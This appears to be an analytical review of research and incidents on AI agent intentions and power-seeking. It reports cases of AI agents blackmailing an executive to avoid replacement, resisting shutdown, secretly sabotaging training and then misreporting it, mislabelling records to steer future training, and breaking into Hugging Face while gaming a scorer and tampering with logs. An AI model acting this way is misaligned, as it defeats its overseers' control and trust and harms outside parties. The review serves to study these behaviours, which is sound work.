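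Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that language models or other AI systems actually have the intentionality that people attribute to them. They discuss several arguments to the contrary. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of dealing with an agent soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may be a stronger illusion. Attah argues that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they choose among many possible things to say. Grindrod argues that a model's words can refer to the world because the model uses a reliable mapping from its internal states to things outside it. Even if he is right that the words have meaning, it would not follow that the model means anything by them.

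Ward and colleagues make a stronger recent argument on the other side, because it depends on what a model does when the situation changes and not on how human it sounds. They argue that GPT-4 adapts to new circumstances across many kinds of task, so their theorem approximately applies and it is reasonable to say the model intends things. They concede that it is unclear how far a language model meets the theorem's assumptions. Their GPT-4 evidence is also a handful of conversations, which is enough to show that the test can be applied but too little to show how consistently the model would pass it.

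The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Freire and colleagues accept that some AI systems are "agentic tools", which can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, and deny only that this shows human-like intentions or moral responsibility. If intending an outcome just means acting in order to bring it about, an agentic tool may already have intentions. Freire and colleagues also treat Dennett's intentional stance as a useful way of talking that implies nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett went further in *True Believers*, arguing that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts. The strength of the evidence for machine intentions therefore depends partly on which of these views one already accepts.

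### What the answer changes

Intent matters for blame, but it is only part of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative would have been costly:

blame = [P(outcome given *a*) − P(outcome given *a*′)] × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′)/*N*

Blame is zero if the action did not raise the probability of the harm, and a larger *N* makes the cost count for less. Suppose the rival had a 20% chance of losing its work anyway, and clearing the folder raised that to 100%. Moving the rival's files out first would have cost 5 more, and *N* is 20. The blame is then 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.6, even though the agent deleted the files only as a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes judge the probability of harm by what the agent should have known instead of what it believed,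 so a drunk driver can't excuse himself by saying he felt safe.

Ordinary speakers and courts also hold people responsible for results they did not strictly intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, someone who keeps pumping water into a house after learning that the water is poisoned poisons the people inside intentionally, even if he is only doing the job he was paid for. Lawyers use "indirect intent" for almost certain side effects, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. Whether a program can deserve blame is a separate question. Calling the deletion intentional would not excuse a company that gave the agent access to a rival's files without good reason.

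Explaining and predicting the agent's behavior depends mainly on knowing what it was trying to achieve. If it wanted to win the ranking, engineers could remove its reason for sabotage by scoring each agent against a fixed standard. If they only protected the files, it might interfere with the rival in some other way. If it needed disk space, a larger disk would solve the problem. If it wanted the rival's work destroyed, neither change would help, and the engineers would have to retrain it or keep it away from other agents. Followers of Dennett and followers of Searle could agree on all of this, even if only Dennett's would say that the agent really intended anything.

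The harm to the rival is the same whether the agent had a purpose, followed a script or made a mistake. The rival has lost its files and needs a backup.

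## What tests and incidents show about present systems

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents many chances to disobey, deceive or harm people, mostly in simulated workplaces. Some agents have also broken into real computer systems. An agent's harmful act has four possible explanations. Controlling or ruining others may be the agent's final goal. It may use harm as a means to finish a task or protect some other goal. It may be playing a role that its instructions or situation suggest. Or it may have made an error, for instance about what its owner allows.

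### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for when an agent pursues an aim of its own against its user's instructions. The researchers gave models from several companies a goal, such as serving American interests, and let them read a fictional firm's messages. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes the best-known result, in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In other scenarios, models could leak confidential documents or cancel an emergency dispatch.

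Error does not explain all of this behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 went ahead with harmful acts even after acknowledging that they were unethical. The blackmail looks most like harm used as a means to a goal, because a model can no longer pursue its goal once it is replaced. But the model could also have been playing a role. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic argues that models may be repeating science-fiction plots in which an AI rebels against being switched off. The behaviour appeared when the model had no clear ethical way out, which is usual in such plots.

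A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the purpose of the study was to have something to show policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The study was not meant to measure how often models blackmail people.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests with later Claude models. Developers who know a test can train against the behaviour it measures, so this progress is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lynch and colleagues therefore searched for different failures in newer models.

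### Sabotage for a cause

In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model in a way that would remove its ability to report on its internal states. The project's records show that the agent has objected twice and the project leader has overruled it and restricted what it may post. The agent then has to run the training.

Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, it made the training ineffective, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but each openly blocked or changed the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

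This sabotage was deliberate, and the agent's reasoning shows that it kept quiet because it expected the team to restart any job it cancelled openly. Its apparent aim was to protect another model, and it gained no lasting power. This supports the view that the harm was a means to another goal. But the scenario had supplied the objections, the quarrel and the leader who would not listen, so the agent may have been playing the role of a principled employee.

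Another experiment gives better evidence about purpose, because the researchers changed only one sentence. They asked models to act as judges in a company's training process and label whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had followed its instructions. In all 18 records, Claude had refused on moral grounds an instruction to help cause distress in AI models or to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

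In one version, the judge read that the company would use records with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 77 of 90 attempts (85.6%). In a second version, the judge read that the company would instead discourage the behaviour in records labelled "compliant", and the error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% with the same change. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time, usually because it treated a principled refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

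The records were the same, so misreading them can't explain these differences. This comparison is close to the formal tests of intent, which secure an outcome and watch whether the behaviour changes. The judges evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training, trying to influence later models' values without permission. This is a form of power-seeking, though its purpose was to preserve refusals that many people would approve of. Models from other companies gave the wrong label between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time. Lynch and colleagues had picked the records for issues that bear on Claude models' values, so the gap doesn't show that the other models are more trustworthy.

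Some of the worst behaviour came from agents obeying a dishonest user rather than pursuing an aim of their own. In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In at least one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without telling the founder.

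Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, apparently to make him change his mind. If that was its purpose, it used coercion as a means to get its code accepted.

### Agents that would not stop

Also in 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Palisade suggested that training on such problems might have rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. Many news reports described the result as self-preservation.

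Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they specified that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own and reported that resistance became rarer but persisted in some models.

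If adding a sentence about priorities stops a model from resisting shutdown, the model probably had no final goal of staying on. It may have misinterpreted which instruction took priority, or it may have resisted in order to finish the task because it found no rule against doing so. The resistance that remained under clear instructions is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but it may still have been a way to finish the task.

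Agents can also ignore an order to stop because they doubt that it is genuine. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had agents maintain a Linux computer and sometimes sent them a security alert telling them to abandon their work. The alert was valid because it included a code from the agents' original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, which the system had no way to provide. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60 to 70%, arguing that somebody had stolen the code to trick it. Grok 4 also treated some alerts as attempts to manipulate it.

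These agents were wrong about who gave the order. Their suspicion had some basis, because the alert arrived as a user's message and attackers do send agents false instructions. The refusals are therefore best explained as errors, and Azarm and colleagues did not count them as power-seeking. An agent that can't recognise a valid order to stop is still dangerous, since its owner may have no other quick way to stop it.

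### How often agents take more than they need

SysAdmin was designed mainly to measure how often agents seek power unprompted. The agents were given ordinary tasks, such as setting up a secure login or finding which program was slowing the computer down. Each task was possible without extra access, though extra access might have helped. Azarm and colleagues counted an action as power-seeking if it acquired resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

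One study tested seven models under four sets of instructions, with ten runs of ten tasks each, for 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these and rejected 11. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the rate ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate check, the judge flagged every run in which a model had been told to seek power, so it could recognise blatant cases.

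Even the few flagged cases contained a good deal of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and often started them before anyone assigned them, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues think its rate of flagged cases would have been lower if they had counted these hallucinations separately.

Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to protecting itself. Some instructions said that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. When its score was below that level, Opus often finished its assigned task and then repaired earlier failures without permission, openly giving the threshold as its reason. This was a mild way to avoid termination, and Opus never gave itself extra permissions or hid what it was doing.

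If the models had a strong wish to survive, the threat of termination should have increased power-seeking. The rate of flagged power-seeking was 2.00% with no threat, 1.00% with a threat alone, and 2.14% with both a threat and a warning that someone would review the work. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Difficulty mattered more. Agents that needed 16 to 20 steps for a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished in five steps or fewer. This pattern fits agents that seek control to finish a task better than agents that want it for its own sake, which would have no obvious reason to seek it mainly when a task is going badly. Longer attempts also give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes, which may explain much of Gemini's share. Grok 4 Fast gave up early on hard tasks, which may explain its clean record as much as restraint does.

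### Weighing a goal against a harm

If an agent uses harm as a means to a goal, it should be more willing to do harm when the goal matters more and the harm is less severe. Jaipersaud and Creager tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts, creating 252 conflicts in which the model could either do the harm or give up the goal. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The milder harms included sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider, and the worst included sending out a false evacuation order.

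They first asked the model which of two losses was worse, for every pair of goals, and which of two harmful acts was more severe. From the answers they gave each goal an importance score *G* and each harm a severity score *H*. Then they put the conflicts to the model and measured how strongly it leaned towards the harm. This leaning, *d*, is on a scale where 0 means even odds, 2 means an 88% chance of choosing the harm and −2 means a 12% chance. They predicted it with a simple formula:

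*d* ≈ *α* + *β*₁*G* − *β*₂*H*

The constants *α*, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the same for every conflict, so a given increase in a goal's importance adds the same amount to *d* whichever harm the goal requires. The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%.

We would expect this from a model that treats harm as a drawback when pursuing a goal. A model that liked doing harm would have no reason to prefer the milder acts. The tested model also placed a hundred deaths and life-threatening injuries among the worst losses, as most people would. But the formula leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, and it describes the model's choices, not the process that produced them. A model could make the same choices by imitating how a person would weigh such things.

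The model was not especially cautious either. When the researchers presented the conflicts in a few lines, it was almost certain to choose the harm in 135 of the 252 conflicts. When they inserted the harmful answer into the conversation and then told the model to act, it did the harm about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% when they inserted the refusal.

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts into more realistic settings, keeping the goals and harms the same.

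| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| A short story, with a choice between two answers | 37.5% |
| The same story, with the model describing its next step | 47.8% |
| The same story, with the model issuing a command | 73.8% |
| A mailbox, where the instructions spell out that only the harm will save the goal | 45.3% |
| The same mailbox, where the model has to work that out | 25.4% |
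| A mailbox where the model must also find the relevant messages | 2.8% |

In 84% of those runs, the model never resolved the conflict, so it neither did the harm nor refused to do it. About 18% of the remaining runs were harmful, but a tester who saw only the 2.8% might think the model had become safe. A more capable model would probably find the messages more often, so its rate of harm could rise even if it were no more willing to do harm.

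### Presidents, generals and rivals

Some tests give the model a role that calls for aggression. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack.

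The models often announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. None ever conceded or withdrew, even when losing badly, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

The results depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games and won 75% of those with a deadline. The reversal makes more sense if a deadline changed what the model had to do to win, since a model with a stable wish to dominate should have been aggressive either way.

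The games are weak evidence that a model would seek power outside them. The instructions told each model to play a national leader in a crisis, described one of the leaders as willing to take risks, and said that the side in the stronger final position would win. Human players also bluff and attack in war games without wanting a war. The study is more useful as a warning about giving models this role in a real crisis. Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

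Huang and colleagues also used assigned roles in many of their tests, but their aim was to learn whether short, cheap tests could predict which models would behave dangerously on long tasks. They used 29 tests to score 13 models on misaligned motives, the ability to do serious harm, and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give 0.096. A model therefore scores low overall if any one factor is close to zero.

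The 13 models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Huang and colleagues compared these scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model did not detect it. The correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95, but the result is still evidence that the short tests measure something relevant.

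It is less clear that these tests measure a wish for power. In the example cases that Huang and colleagues present, the instructions themselves prompt much of the behaviour. One tells the agent that it is the supreme judge of how intelligence will develop, another that competing for a server involves shutting others down, and a third tells it to secretly keep a piece of malicious software. An agent that does these things may be playing a role or obeying an order. The models scored highest on bias in favour of AI and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which were not the most threatening motives tested. Scores for power-seeking and self-preservation were middling and varied a good deal between models.

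Three Qwen models, however, scored 18 to 33% higher on misaligned motives when they reasoned before answering. Huang and colleagues then retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on examples aimed at its weakest points, which were self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. A fixed drive to dominate seems an unlikely cause of the failures, because training that partly targeted sycophancy reduced them.

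### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three outside investigators study the incident: two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

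OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another in separate environments, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

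OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. METR found instead that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked. The agents had found a way to cheat and needed to know what the scorer would accept.

This incident is the strongest evidence so far that agents will seek power in the real world as a means to other goals. The agents gained access that nobody had granted them, recruited one another and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, all apparently for a better score. METR's account of the motive contains no sign that they wanted to rule Hugging Face or harm its staff. They might have had no reason to attack if OpenAI had fully described the scorer to them.

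Error and role-play may have contributed. The test was about breaking into computers, so some agents may have treated Hugging Face as another target. But at least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, so it was possible to tell the exercise from a real attack. The agents also had a common purpose, though they shared no role that told them to conspire.

One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and hiding information and influencing the scorer had become useful. These views are compatible, because an agent that attacks a company for something as minor as a test score is alarming for that reason.

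Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and later found the fourth in records the search had missed. A model that believes it is in a closed exercise may attack a real system by mistake, so the break-ins alone do not show that the models were willing to harm outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

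### Why the evidence could mislead

Most of the tests are artificial, and researchers often choose the scenarios because they produce failures. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario largely on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model from another company might behave well only because nobody had adjusted the scenario to make it fail. Such tests show that a behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it will happen in ordinary use.

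Models may also notice that they are in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

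An agent's written account of its reasons is useful but not decisive evidence, because it may leave out what actually influenced the agent. Transcripts can also be false, and noze reports that 7% of those the investigators examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed. OpenAI could also redact METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

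AI judges introduce another source of error. The judges in the labelling experiment knowingly gave false labels to avoid certain consequences, so a judge in a safety test might do the same. Azarm and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro both as their judge and as one of the models it judged. It gave itself the highest rate of power-seeking, so it showed no obvious bias in its own favour. Reviewers checked every task it had flagged but only some of those it had passed. They found no missed cases in the first 51 passed tasks they checked. That result could still occur if 5% of the remaining passed tasks, more than 130, were missed cases. The reviewers then checked more tasks, so the real number is probably lower, but the study does not rule out some missed cases.

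Rare behaviour is hard to measure but can still matter a great deal. A model that never does something in 20 test runs might still do it in as many as 14% of runs overall. At the corrected SysAdmin average of 1.4% of tasks, an agent would have a 76% chance of seeking power at least once in 100 independent tasks. The three incidents that Anthropic first found came from about 141,000 records, or roughly one in 47,000. If that were the true rate, a test with 2,800 tasks would have about a 6% chance of turning up at least one.

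### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies was designed to compare all four explanations. A study that did so might give an agent several days of work moving a simulated company's records to a new computer system. Another program would play an administrator who sometimes pauses the work. The agent could wait, ask him to reconsider, lock him out, or threaten to reveal something from his messages.

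The researchers would first measure how often the agent locks him out or threatens him. They would then change one feature of the test at a time, since each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Change | The agent wants control as a final goal | Control is a means to finish the work | The agent is playing a role | The agent mistakes what it may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
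| Another system is certain to finish the work | Continues | Stops | Continues | May stop |
| Nothing in the wording recalls a story about rebellious AI | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The instructions plainly forbid locking anyone out or threatening him | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Controlling the administrator would slow the work down | Continues, at a cost | Stops | Depends on the story | May stop |

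A clear rule might also restrain an agent that already knew it was going too far. To distinguish this from a mistake, the researchers could ask separate copies of the agent what the original instructions allowed before adding the rule. If the copies said that a lockout was forbidden, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the agent's behavior.

The last change would be the best test of a wish to dominate. If an agent gave up some of its score to control a person who was not in its way, and did so across differently worded versions of the task, its behaviour would be hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task. None of the studies described here has reported such behaviour, but most of them did not test for it, and neither did Pilgrim's simulated market.

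People who do not know which version they are reading should classify the results, with an AI judge only as a first filter. If the agent locked the administrator out in 2% of runs and a change reduced this to 0.5%, the researchers would need about 860 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder tasks might reduce the number of runs needed, since agents in SysAdmin sought power more often on long tasks. If the rate started at 8.7% and fell by the same proportion, about 190 runs of each version would be enough.

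The researchers should also test the changes in combination, because an agent can act for more than one reason. It might lock the administrator out only when its work depends on doing so and the wording also recalls a story about a machine in danger. Either change alone would then prevent the lockout, and researchers who tested only one would attribute the whole effect to that cause.
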